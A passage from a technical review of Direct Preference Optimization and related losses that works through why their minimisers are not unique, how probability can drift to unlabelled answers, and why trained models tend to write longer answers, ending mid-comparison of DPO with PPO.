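| Policy A | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.688 |
| Policy B | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.688 |

Before rounding, policy B gives the short answer a probability of 0.016 and the medium answer 0.118, which is the same ratio of 7.4. Policy B writes the long answer most of the time and makes the medium answer only about a third as probable as under the reference model, although raters preferred the medium answer.

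There are infinitely many other solutions, one for each probability below 100% that the long answer might receive. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the general rule in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, so does any policy made by multiplying the probabilities of all the answers in the data by one common factor and spreading the remaining probability over the other answers in any way. Policy B follows from policy A with a common factor of 0.18.

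The two policies are optimal under different assumptions about a comparison missing from the data. Policy A is the best KL-penalised policy if raters would choose the long answer over the medium one 47.5% of the time, and policy B is the best if they would choose it 55% of the time. This difference of 7.5 percentage points in an unrecorded preference separates a policy that writes the long answer a quarter of the time from one that writes it seven-eighths of the time. Separating the two preference rates by two standard errors would take about 180 comparisons of that pair, but most preference datasets have only one or a few labels per pair.

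Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO* (a method later renamed C2-DPO), draw this freedom as a line. Put the probability of the rejected answer on one axis and that of the preferred answer on the other. If the preferred answer should win with probability $1-\varepsilon$, the loss is lowest wherever

$$\pi(y_w) = \eta\,\pi(y_l), \qquad \eta = \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

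This is one equation for two unknown probabilities, and its solutions form a straight line through the origin. In the three-answer example, $\eta$ is $(0.55/0.45)^{10} \approx 7.4$. Asadi and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 1/11$, $\beta = 1$ and reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, which give $\eta = 20$. One solution is 0.4 for the preferred answer and 0.02 for the rejected one, which makes both more probable than they were under the reference model. Another is 0.001 and 0.00005, which makes both less probable. (The paper prints 0.0002 for the last number, which would make the ratio 5.) The line runs from the origin, where the model never writes either answer, to the point where the two probabilities add up to one.

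### More answers than pairs

Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 work on overoptimization extends the argument to whole datasets by adapting a proof from *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023). They write the policy as a very long vector, with an entry $\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ for every possible answer to every prompt. Each preference pair becomes a row of a matrix $Q$, with +1 in the column of the preferred answer, −1 in the column of the rejected answer and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a row by the vector gives the difference between the two log-ratios, and $\beta$ times that difference is the margin. The losses of DPO, IPO and SLiC depend on the policy only through these products.

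Adding any vector in the null space of $Q$, meaning any vector that $Q$ maps to zero, therefore leaves every margin and the loss unchanged. In the three-answer example, $Q$ has the single row $(-1, 1, 0)$, with the answers ordered short, medium, long. The product stays the same when the log-probabilities of the short and medium answers fall by the same amount, and also when that of the long answer rises. Probabilities must still add up to one, so the two changes have to go together. Subtracting 1.73 from the log-probabilities of the short and medium answers and adding 1.27 to that of the long answer turns policy A into policy B.

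The null space is enormous for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{376}$ possible answers of 80 tokens, while a dataset of a million pairs supplies a million rows, each of which removes at most one dimension of freedom.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that infinitely many minimisers place weight on out-of-distribution answers if two conditions hold:

- the null space of $Q$ contains a change, other than no change at all, that affects only answers in the data;
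- every prompt has at least one possible answer that is not in the data.

The proof starts from one minimiser and uses the change from the first condition to lower the probability of some answers in the data. It then moves that probability to answers outside the data, which doesn't change the loss because their columns in $Q$ contain only zeros.

The condition about unseen answers holds for practically any prompt. Any pair satisfies the null-space condition, because lowering the log-probabilities of both answers equally never changes the difference between them. Rafailov and colleagues consider this condition harder to meet and suggest that conflicting labels can satisfy it, but what such labels add is a minimum at a finite log-ratio. In their example, answer $y_1$ beats $y_2$ once and loses to it once, and a third answer appears in no pair. The loss is lowest whenever the first two answers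 are equally probable, as in (0.5, 0.5, 0). They also list (0, 0, 1) as a minimiser, but the log-ratio of the first two answers is undefined there because it is the logarithm of zero over zero, so it is better to treat (0, 0, 1) as a limit. The policies (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) and (0.0001, 0.0001, 0.9998) are true minimisers, and others lie arbitrarily close to (0, 0, 1).

### Pairs that raters labelled only once

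Without conflicting labels, DPO has no finite minimum. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) study a dataset in which no answer appears in more than one pair, so no preferred answer is also a rejected one. They assume that the policy has a separate parameter for every answer. The loss then keeps falling as the probability of every rejected answer goes to zero, as in the case that led to IPO. The preferred answers only need a probability above zero, however small, and the rest can go to answers that nobody has labelled.

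Suppose the raters in the three-answer example had made only one comparison and chosen the medium answer over the short one. A policy that gives the medium answer a probability of 0.999 and the short answer about $10^{-20}$ has a margin of 4.6 and a loss of 0.01. A policy that gives the medium answer 0.001, the short answer $10^{-23}$ and the long answer 0.999 has the same margin and loss. Fisch and colleagues describe this second kind of outcome as an unusual form of overfitting. An overfitted model normally reproduces its training examples too closely, but this one almost never writes anything like the good answers it trained on.

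A larger $\beta$ does not rule this out. With $\beta = 0.5$, the medium answer needs to be only 10,000 times as probable as the short one for the loss to reach 0.01, instead of $10^{20}$ times. The gradient therefore fades after a smaller change in the policy, but the long answer can still have 99.9% of the probability. Fisch and colleagues say that $\beta$ can slow the optimiser's approach to the degenerate solution but cannot change which solution it reaches.

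This happens because the KL penalty in the RLHF objective covers every answer the policy could write, whereas $\beta$ in the DPO loss multiplies only the log-ratios of the two labelled answers. Policy B is still the best KL-penalised policy for some reward function, one that rates the long answer highest, but the labels provide no evidence for or against that reward.

IPO's finite target stops the margin from growing without limit, as it can under DPO. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes this weakness of DPO to the lack of a reward model, which would otherwise provide regularisation. But IPO's target also constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two labelled answers. With one pair and one unseen answer, an IPO minimiser can give the unseen answer any share of the probability below 100%, just as a DPO minimiser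 can.

### When the optimum is unique

In the three-answer example, comparing the long answer with just one of the others would be enough to determine a unique optimal policy. If raters chose long over medium 45% of the time, the long answer would need the same probability as the short one, and the only policy that minimises the DPO loss would be (0.106, 0.788, 0.106). Raters wouldn't need to compare long with short, because they would have compared both with medium.

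More generally, we can draw a point for each possible answer and a line between any two that raters have compared. If the lines connect all the points, the comparisons can determine all the probability ratios. If the points form separate groups, the comparisons can determine the ratios within each group but not how the total probability divides among the groups. The original example has two groups, one containing short and medium and the other only long, so the comparisons leave one number free, the probability of long.

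Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove uniqueness for the case in which every answer has some chance of entering a comparison, so that with unlimited data raters compare every pair. Write $\theta_i$ for the implicit reward of answer $i$. If one changes the rewards in a direction $v$, the curvature of the DPO loss is

$$\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\sigma'(\theta_i - \theta_j)\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

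where $w_{ij}$ is the frequency with which raters compare answers $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma'$, the slope of the logistic function, is always positive. The sum is zero only if $v_i = v_j$ for every compared pair. When the lines connect all the answers, this forces every $v_i$ to be the same. The only change without curvature then adds one constant to all the rewards, and the requirement that probabilities add up to one excludes it. Uniqueness therefore needs only a connected drawing, not a comparison of every pair.

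The curvature argument shows that there is at most one optimum, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. If an answer or group of answers wins every comparison against the rest, DPO's loss keeps falling as before and never reaches a minimum. SLiC's hinge loss, by contrast, is flat above the threshold, so when the labels all agree, many policies can reach a loss of zero even if the comparisons connect every answer.

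For IPO, the unique optimum that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved under full coverage has an explicit formula:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \text{ beats } y')\big]\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution the compared answers are drawn from. Suppose that $\mu$ is uniform over the three answers, and that raters would choose medium over short 55% of the time, long over medium 55% of the time, and long over short 60% of the time. If comparing an answer with itself counts as a tie, the average chances of winning are 0.45 for short, 0.50 for medium and 0.55 for long. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives short, medium and long probabilities of 0.186, 0.307 and 0.506. The long answer's share now depends on how often it wins.

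Connecting $N$ answers takes at least $N-1$ pairs. For answers of 80 tokens, that is about $10^{376}$ pairs, far more than any dataset holds. Changing the loss can also remove the freedom. According to *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025), the freedom arises because DPO on sampled pairs keeps only a simplified version of a regulariser that should run over all possible answers. Restoring the complete version holds the probability ratios of unseen answers at a fixed baseline. But computing it exactly requires going through every answer, so in practice one has to approximate it.

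Even a unique optimum can depend on how often raters compare each pair of answers, as well as on which answers they prefer. Take the earlier case that Bradley-Terry cannot fit, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each by three to one. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the optimal DPO policy with $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference model makes A about 1,900 times as probable as B. If they hardly ever compare A with C, the factor rises to about 59,000, even though their preferences are the same. Chen and colleagues prove that the DPO optimum is independent of how often each answer appears in the comparisons if and only if the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. For IPO, they show that even when the preferences rank the answers consistently, the choice of $\mu$ can put the best answer in any place except the last.

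Small changes in the data can change how DPO ranks answers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three answers and groups of users who want different things. Raising the sampling frequency of the third answer from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data and complete coverage. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) reaches a similar result for labels that do follow Bradley-Terry. Because the policy cannot represent every reward function, it has to fit some pairs at the expense of others. Depending on which pairs are most common, DPO moves the policy in the right direction, in the wrong one, or not at all. Better coverage removes the freedom described above, but the result still depends on how often each pair appears.

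### Does training reach the bad solutions?

Even if a bad policy minimises the loss, training need not reach it. Training starts at the reference model, follows the gradient and usually stops early, so of the many minimisers, it might well reach a harmless one.

In the simplest case, the three-answer policy has one adjustable score per answer, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, and is trained by gradient descent. Each step raises the medium answer's score, lowers the short answer's score by the same amount and does not change the long answer's score. Training ends at (0.09, 0.67, 0.24), which is policy A. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for a single gradient step. If an answer appears in no pair, the step does not change its probability, provided that answers do not affect one another through shared parameters. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025)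 stresses that the DPO loss contains no explicit gradient signal to make good answers outside the data more likely.

Answers in a language model do share parameters. Fisch and colleagues show what this can lead to in a "bag of words" model, which is simple enough to solve. The model gives each token a single score and draws each token of an answer independently, ignoring order. Suppose the vocabulary is *the*, *cat*, *dog* and *sat*, the reference model finds all four equally likely, and raters prefer "the cat sat" to "the dog sat". The two answers differ in one word, so the gradient raises the score of *cat*, lowers that of *dog* by the same amount, and leaves the other scores unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probabilities change as follows.

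| Score of *cat* | DPO loss | "the cat sat" | "the dog sat" | "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.626 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 0.513 | 0.9% | 0.02% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 0.371 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 89.7% |

The loss falls throughout training, but the preferred answer's probability rises slightly at first and then drops almost to zero, while the model learns to repeat the word that distinguished the two answers. Fisch and colleagues prove this for answers of equal length. Probability moves to sequences containing only the tokens most over-represented in the preferred answer, and an upper limit on the preferred answer's probability falls with every step. The decline is faster when the two answers are similar, so stopping early can protect similar pairs only by leaving dissimilar ones undertrained.

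A real language model takes word order into account, so it can learn to write *cat* after *the* without writing it everywhere. The bag-of-words example proves that gradient descent can reach a degenerate solution, but not that it usually will. Experiments with small neural networks are somewhat closer to practice. Rafailov and colleagues used a toy problem in which a recurrent network, the policy, repeatedly chooses one of three actions, much as a language model chooses tokens. The dataset contained one preference between two sequences. They first trained the network to imitate the preferred sequence and then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC. With all three methods, both sequences in the pair lost probability, and some sequences outside the pair gained substantial probability.

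Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, saw the same shift happen over the course of training. Their network chose among ten answers to each of four prompts. Eight of the answers appeared in the preference pairs and started with a probability of 0.12 each, which left 0.04 for the two unseen answers together. The preferred answers gained probability early in DPO training but later lost it, while the unseen answers gained. Yan and colleagues attribute the reversal to the gradient on the rejected answer's probability, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. This explanation depends on measuring the gradient with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, DPO's gradients on the preferred and rejected answers are always equal and opposite, so the reversal must also depend on how the network's parameters link the answers. Yan and colleagues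 also say that the toy model amplifies the effect.

Similarity between answers also appears to matter when the data are text. Kim and colleagues trained a model for one step on a single pair, which made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. An answer similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely, while the probabilities of unrelated answers hardly changed. When they took one step on a large set of pairs, many of the preferred answers became less likely. Their explanation is that an update meant for one answer also changes the probabilities of others that resemble it.

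Researchers have repeatedly observed this fall in the probability of preferred answers when they train full-size language models with DPO. It is weaker evidence of a degenerate policy than it seems. When developers have fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred answers, as they usually do, those answers are roughly typical of what it writes. For answers drawn from the reference model itself, the average change in log-probability is

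$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference model. As Rafailov and colleagues point out, the preferred answers must then lose probability on average whenever training changes the model, whether it gets better or worse. In their experiments on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, win rates at first rose as the preferred answers became less likely, and declined only after the fall had gone beyond a certain point. Some loss of probability accompanied the improvement.

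A shift of probability to answers outside the data is not alarming in itself. Any particular answer is so improbable that virtually everything a language model writes, before or after training, is absent from the preference pairs. The theorems treat all unseen answers alike, whether they are slight rewordings of a preferred answer or three pages of repetition. For a real model, it matters which kind gains probability, and that depends on how the network generalises from the pairs.

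The same Pythia experiments give a more direct sign that the loss does not fully determine the policy. Rafailov and colleagues compared the training loss of many models with their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, and found no strong relationship, so a developer would have had little reason to expect the best answers from the model with the lowest loss. They also measured how accurately the implicit reward picked the preferred answer in a pair. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had almost no correlation with the win rate, and for IPO, the weak correlation disappeared among models of the same size. Differences in $\beta$ make the losses harder to compare, because $\beta$ affects the loss directly, and overfitting could also weaken the relationship between loss and win rate.

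## Why do models move towards length rather than something else?

The policies that fit a set of preference pairs equally well differ in countless ways, and most of them have nothing to do with length. Trained models still tend to write more. Researchers have offered three explanations:

- **Biased labels:** raters and judges prefer longer answers, and the model learns this from them.
- **Extrapolation:** the model picks up a weak link between length and preference, then extends it to answers far longer than any in the data.
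- **Arithmetic:** the loss itself favours length, because it adds up a contribution from every token.

More than one of these explanations can be true, but they predict different results when longer answers in the data win no more often than shorter ones.

### Biased labels

In the Helpful and Harmless conversations and the Reddit summaries, the preferred answers are only about three or four tokens longer than the rejected ones, so a model that copied the preferred answers would write hardly more than before. This small difference can explain why length increases rather than decreases, but something must amplify it for length to double.

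Changing only the preference labels changes the length of a model's answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trains models on pairs of answers, one from a larger model and one from a smaller model, and by default labels the larger model's answer as preferred. When GPT-4o labelled the same pairs instead, the resulting model wrote about 200 characters more per answer on AlpacaEval, which the paper attributes to GPT-4o's bias towards long answers.

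Yet a stronger bias in the labels does not reliably produce more growth. Singhal and colleagues ran DPO on the three datasets that they had used for PPO:

| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | Average tokens before DPO | After DPO | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD | 63% | 59 | 68 | 15% |
| Stack | 60% | 203 | 248 | 22% |
| WebGPT | 56% | 100 | 164 | 64% |

The dataset with the weakest length bias produced by far the most growth in length. The comparison covers only three datasets, and its measure of bias counts how often the longer answer won without accounting for how much longer it was. The Stack answers also started close to the length limit. Still, the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply absorb the length preference in their labels.

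Some newer datasets have much larger length gaps because developers build them by pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) measured several of these datasets. When Qwen3-4B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the preferred answer was longer in 82% of pairs, by a median of 510 characters. With Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 2 9B, it was longer in 87%, by a median of 723 characters. A model trained on such data could distinguish most preferred answers from rejected ones by length alone, and training would need to amplify the length bias in the labels much less to produce long outputs.

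### Extrapolation beyond the data

In the three-answer example, raters chose the medium answer over the short one 55% of the time and never saw the long one. A policy with a separate parameter for each answer ends training with a probability of 24% for the long answer. Now suppose that the policy has only one adjustable number, a weight $w$ on length:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{w\,\ell(y)}$$

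where $\ell(y)$ is 1 for the short answer, 2 for the medium and 3 for the long. Fitting the labels requires $\beta w = \log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is about 2. Each step up in length then multiplies the probability by 7.4, from short to medium because the raters said so, and from medium to long because the policy has no other way to generalise. The long answer ends up with 87%. The loss is 0.688 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the policy generalises.

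The effect is stronger the further the long answer is outside the data. If the three answers have 40, 80 and 240 tokens, and the weight applies to each token, the increase from medium to long is four times the increase from short to medium. The long answer then gets 99.96% of the probability, based on a 55% preference between two much shorter answers.

A language model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, and every answer has a length. Even a weak preference for longer answers can therefore add up across the whole dataset, while most other qualities that make an answer better differ from prompt to prompt.

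Park and colleagues looked for such a preference in models they had trained with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. They computed the implicit reward of many answers and regressed it linearly on length. Length explained little or none of the variation in reward on the preferred and rejected answers in the dataset, but 30 to 46% on answers the trained models wrote. They conclude that DPO exploits length outside the range of its data, much as PPO exploits the errors of a reward model.

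The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the trained model wrote the second set of answers. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times a sum of log-ratios, one per token. When the tokens come from the trained policy, the average log-ratio at each position is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Longer answers will therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards under any policy that differs from the reference model, whether or not that policy favors long answers. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues also found the correlation in models trained with a length penalty, which largely stopped the growth in length.

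For answers typical of the reference model, the average log-ratio at each position is zero or negative, so we would expect the implicit reward to fall with length. Even the nearly flat line that Park and colleagues found on the dataset could therefore indicate a mild preference for longer answers.

A separate reward model avoids the problem, since its score is not a sum of log-ratios. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports on a reward model trained on the same Helpful and Harmless data. It scored 4,000 answers from a supervised model and gave clearly higher scores to the longer ones. A difference of a few tokens between preferred and rejected answers was apparently enough for the reward model to learn a strong association between length and quality, although some of the longer answers may also have been better.

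The association can grow if developers use the implicit reward to label new data. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) did this with newly generated answers. The preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, whereas the paper describes the length differences in UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, as almost unbiased. Another round of DPO on the new pairs would use labels that favour length far more than those in the first round.

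#### Model size and the KL budget

In their work on overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues extended the regression to Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on Reddit summaries. They sampled answers to held-out prompts and fitted

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon$$

separately for each model and checkpoint, where $|y|$ is the length in tokens, $\gamma$ the slope and $\varepsilon$ the part that length leaves unexplained. Length explained much more of the variation in the 1B model than in the two larger ones. At every size, it explained more when the policy had stayed closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity, whether because it is small or because it has little KL divergence to spend, relies on the simplest features first.

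This fits the early doubling in Park and colleagues' run on the conversations, which came while the policy was still close to the reference model. But the regression uses each model's own samples, so the objection above applies too. The regression also measures the share of the variation that length explains, which can fall because the model has learned other things. Larger models do not necessarily write less. In the Tülu 2 family, DPO lengthened the largest model's answers at least as much as the smallest model's. Singhal and colleagues tried larger reward models, based on Llama-2 13B, and found them only slightly more accurate, so they doubted that size was the main obstacle.

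### The arithmetic of the loss

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a small increase in every token's log-probability adds up to a larger reward for a longer answer. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.05 nats, a 100-token answer gains 5 nats and a 200-token answer gains 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rewards are 0.5 and 1.0, although the two answers improved equally per token. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO therefore overestimates the reward when the preferred answer is longer and underestimates it when that answer is shorter.

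#### A stopping example

The simplest change that applies to every token is a change in the chance of stopping. As an illustration, take a model that ends its answer with probability 1/80 at each token, so that its answers average 80 tokens. Halving that chance to 1/160 doubles the average length. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the log-ratio between the new and the old model is

$$\log\frac{1/160}{1/80} + (n-1)\log\frac{159/160}{79/80} \;\approx\; -0.693 + 0.0063\,(n-1)$$

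The model's log-probability for an answer falls by 0.693 nats at the final token, where the model is now half as likely to stop, and rises by 0.0063 nats at every token before it. For a preferred answer of 80 tokens and a rejected one of 76, the drop at the final token cancels, leaving a difference of four tokens, or 0.025 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin rises by about 0.0025, and the loss falls from 0.6931 to 0.6919. If the 76-token answer had been the preferred one, the loss would have risen by the same amount. Doubling the length of everything the model writes therefore barely changes the loss on this pair.

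The change also requires a KL divergence of only 0.31 nats from the old model, about the same as turning one 50-50 choice in the answer into an 87-13 choice.

A tiny push can still go a long way if it is consistent. Suppose that both answers in every pair come from the original model and that each extra token adds a small reward $s$. For a length difference of $d$, the longer answer then wins with probability of about $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{sd}{4}$, and the preferred answers are longer than the rejected ones by an average of

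$$\tfrac{s}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[d^2] = s \times \text{variance of answer length}$$

The variance here is 80 × 79, or 6,320, so an average gap of four tokens corresponds to $s \approx 0.00063$. DPO fits this reward with a log-ratio of $s/\beta$ per token, which is 0.0063 at $\beta = 0.1$. Halving the chance of stopping gives the same log-ratio. So if the model can adjust only its chance of stopping, the policy that minimises the loss writes answers of about 160 tokens, twice the original length.

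So a four-token gap can be enough to double the average length, provided that the model turns it into a general preference for length and $\beta$ is small. The calculation is crude because it attributes the whole gap to length, whereas a real network can attribute part of it to content. It also ignores the natural endings of real answers, since a model is much more likely to stop after finishing a recipe than in the middle of one. The result depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the average rises only to about 89 tokens, and with $\beta = 0.05$, the model would never stop.

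#### The length-sensitivity argument

On this account the loss amplifies a length preference but does not create one. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, claim more, namely that DPO is biased towards long answers by construction. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and find

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi(y_w)} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi(y_l)}\right| = \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi(y_w)}$$

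A longer answer is usually less probable, so the loss is more sensitive to its probability. At 1.25 nats per token, an answer of 80 tokens has a log-probability of −100 and one of 76 tokens has −95, so the shorter answer is $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable. Liu and colleagues argue that DPO therefore mainly raises the longer answer's probability when that answer is preferred, and mainly lowers it when that answer is rejected. Lowering it need not make the short preferred answer any more likely. Length would then grow even if long and short answers were preferred equally often.

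Like Yan and colleagues' explanation of their toy model, Liu and colleagues' argument is weak because it differentiates with respect to the answers' probabilities, while training adjusts the network's parameters. A change in a parameter changes an answer's probability in proportion to the probability itself. That factor cancels the one in Liu and colleagues' ratio, so the two log-probabilities have equal weight in the gradient, however long the answers are. A longer answer still contributes more terms, one for each token, whether it is preferred or rejected.

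The stopping example makes the symmetry explicit. If $p$ is the chance of stopping, controlled by the parameter $u = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the derivative of an $n$-token answer's log-probability with respect to $u$ is $1 - np$. For a preferred answer of $n_w$ tokens and a rejected one of $n_l$, the difference between the derivatives is $-p\,(n_w - n_l)$. With answers of 80 and 76 tokens, this difference is −0.05 if the longer one is preferred and +0.05 if the shorter one is. Opposite labels therefore cancel, leaving no drift towards length.

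A real model could behave less symmetrically. It might make a long rejected answer less likely by changing its wording without changing its length. But it could equally make a long preferred answer more likely through its wording, so this does not favour length either. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the related argument that the curvature of the logarithm lets the rejected answer dominate training and can push probability towards answers outside the data. Even where that happens, those answers could be either longer or shorter.

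Lu and colleagues' explanation has a similar gap. They say pairs with overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient, but a pair's weight in the gradient falls as its margin grows, whatever produced the margin.

Liu and colleagues also estimate how sensitive different models are to length. Their method, LD-DPO, discounts the extra tokens in the longer answer, and they define a model's sensitivity as the discount that gives the best benchmark results. It was 0.7 for Llama2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 0.4 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, so they infer that more capable models are less sensitive. Their own measurements of answer length under ordinary DPO do not follow that order. On AlpacaEval, answers grew by 8%, 21% and 17% respectively, with the smallest increase in the supposedly most sensitive model.

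#### Where in the answer the change occurs

Treating the shift per token as constant is a simplification. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared a Llama 3 model trained with DPO to its supervised starting point at each position in the answer. The divergence was largest in the first tokens and then faded. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on preference pairs with the second half of every answer removed. Its length-controlled win rate was 25.2%, compared with 24.9% when trained on complete answers. Most of what the model learned about quality from DPO in this experiment seems to have come from the first half of the answers.

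That does not rule out a change in stopping, because halving the chance of stopping produces a divergence of only 0.002 nats per token, too small to notice next to the changes that Qi and colleagues plot on a scale that runs up to 0.35. The opening can also determine the length. If a model learns to begin with "Here are ten ways to", those five words commit it to a long answer.

### Data with no length bias, or the opposite one

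The explanations are easiest to tell apart on data where longer answers have no advantage, or where shorter ones win.

| Explanation | Longer answers usually win | No length bias | Shorter answers usually win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, copied without amplification | Slightly longer | No change | Slightly shorter |
| Labels, amplified by extrapolation | Much longer | No fixed direction | Much shorter |
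| A loss that favours length by construction | Much longer | Longer | Longer, or less short than the labels imply |

Singhal and colleagues' balanced version of the Stack data, in which longer and shorter answers won equally often, is relevant to the middle column. With this data, PPO made the model's answers shorter than they had been before training, so removing the label bias did more than stop answers from growing longer. However, PPO's reward is a single score for the whole answer, so the experiment does not test the effect of DPO's sum over tokens.

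Lu and colleagues used DPO to train the 13B Tülu 2 model on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. Training on longer preferred answers gave an average score of 51.0 on five benchmarks, close to the 52.0 from the full dataset. Training on shorter ones lowered the average to 40.6. The worst result was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as writing more than 400 words. The score there fell from 37% before training to 6%.

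Lu and colleagues interpret the collapse as a sign that DPO underestimates the reward of short answers. The collapse would also occur if the model had learned the reversed preference too well and begun to write answers too short to be useful. They compared benchmark scores, not answer lengths, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right. In either case, the consistent preference for short answers affected the model trained with DPO.

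Their remedy, SamPO, doubles as a test of the arithmetic. For each pair, it draws a random sample of tokens from the longer answer, so that both answers contribute the same number of log-ratios. If unequal token counts cause the growth, equalising them should remove most of it. The results vary widely:

- In Lu and colleagues' runs with the 13B Tülu 2 model, DPO raised the average from 262 to 372 tokens, and SamPO raised it to 339, which removes 30% of the increase.
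- In Liu and colleagues' runs with six Llama and Qwen models, SamPO removed between 9% and 59% of the increase on AlpacaEval.
- With Pythia 2.8B, SamPO cut the conversation answers from 250 to 113 tokens but lengthened the Reddit summaries from 54 to 70.
- *BA-DPO* (2026) tested SamPO on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from human annotators, using models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The answers came out longer than under ordinary DPO at both sizes.

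Unequal token counts seem to matter in some settings, but they cannot be the main cause everywhere. The test is imperfect because dropping tokens at random also discards some information about content.

Other losses do favour length because of how they are defined, regardless of raters' preferences. GRPO in its standard form divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer receives a tenth of the penalty that each token in a wrong 100-token answer does. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that training only on wrong answers therefore encourages longer outputs, while training only on correct ones encourages shorter outputs, because a short correct answer gets more credit per token.

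Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, use a reward based on how evenly an answer spreads its information, measured by the variation in log-probability from token to token. In one comparison, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct twice on the same preference pairs, changing only the sign of this reward. When they rewarded variation, the answers shrank to about half their original length. When they rewarded evenness, the answers grew to nearly five times that length, probably because long stretches of predictable nonsense lower the variation. The same change hardly affected the length of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers. The form of the loss can therefore affect length more than the preference labels do, but the size of this effect depends on the model.

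Without a length signal, a model can still learn from features other than quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* includes a dataset, built for the Olmo 2 family, that has little length bias. The preferred answer is longer in 55% of pairs, by a median of 64 characters. The researchers found that formatting, such as bold type and headings, could still distinguish preferred from rejected answers in Olmo 2 pairs, and training on one set of these pairs gave poor results. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this is general, because features such as length, confidence and agreement with the user are correlated with one another and partly informative about quality, so a policy that can no longer gain from one of them tends to move towards another.

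## Do PPO and DPO arrive at the same policy?

DPO is derived from the objective that PPO maximises, and many developers adopted it as a way to get the same policy with less computation. Researchers have since proved that the two methods can arrive at different policies, while other proofs, which rest on different assumptions, show that they must arrive at the same one. All of these proofs treat PPO as a perfect optimiser that finds the single best policy for a given reward model.

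### The case for a difference

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves that every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are ones PPO can't reach. The first result follows from DPO's derivation, in which a reward function and its best KL-penalised policy give the same loss on the preference pairs. A reward function that minimises the reward-model loss therefore leads to a policy that minimises the DPO loss.

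For the second half, they give a counterexample with three answers and a single label, in which the first answer beats the second.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

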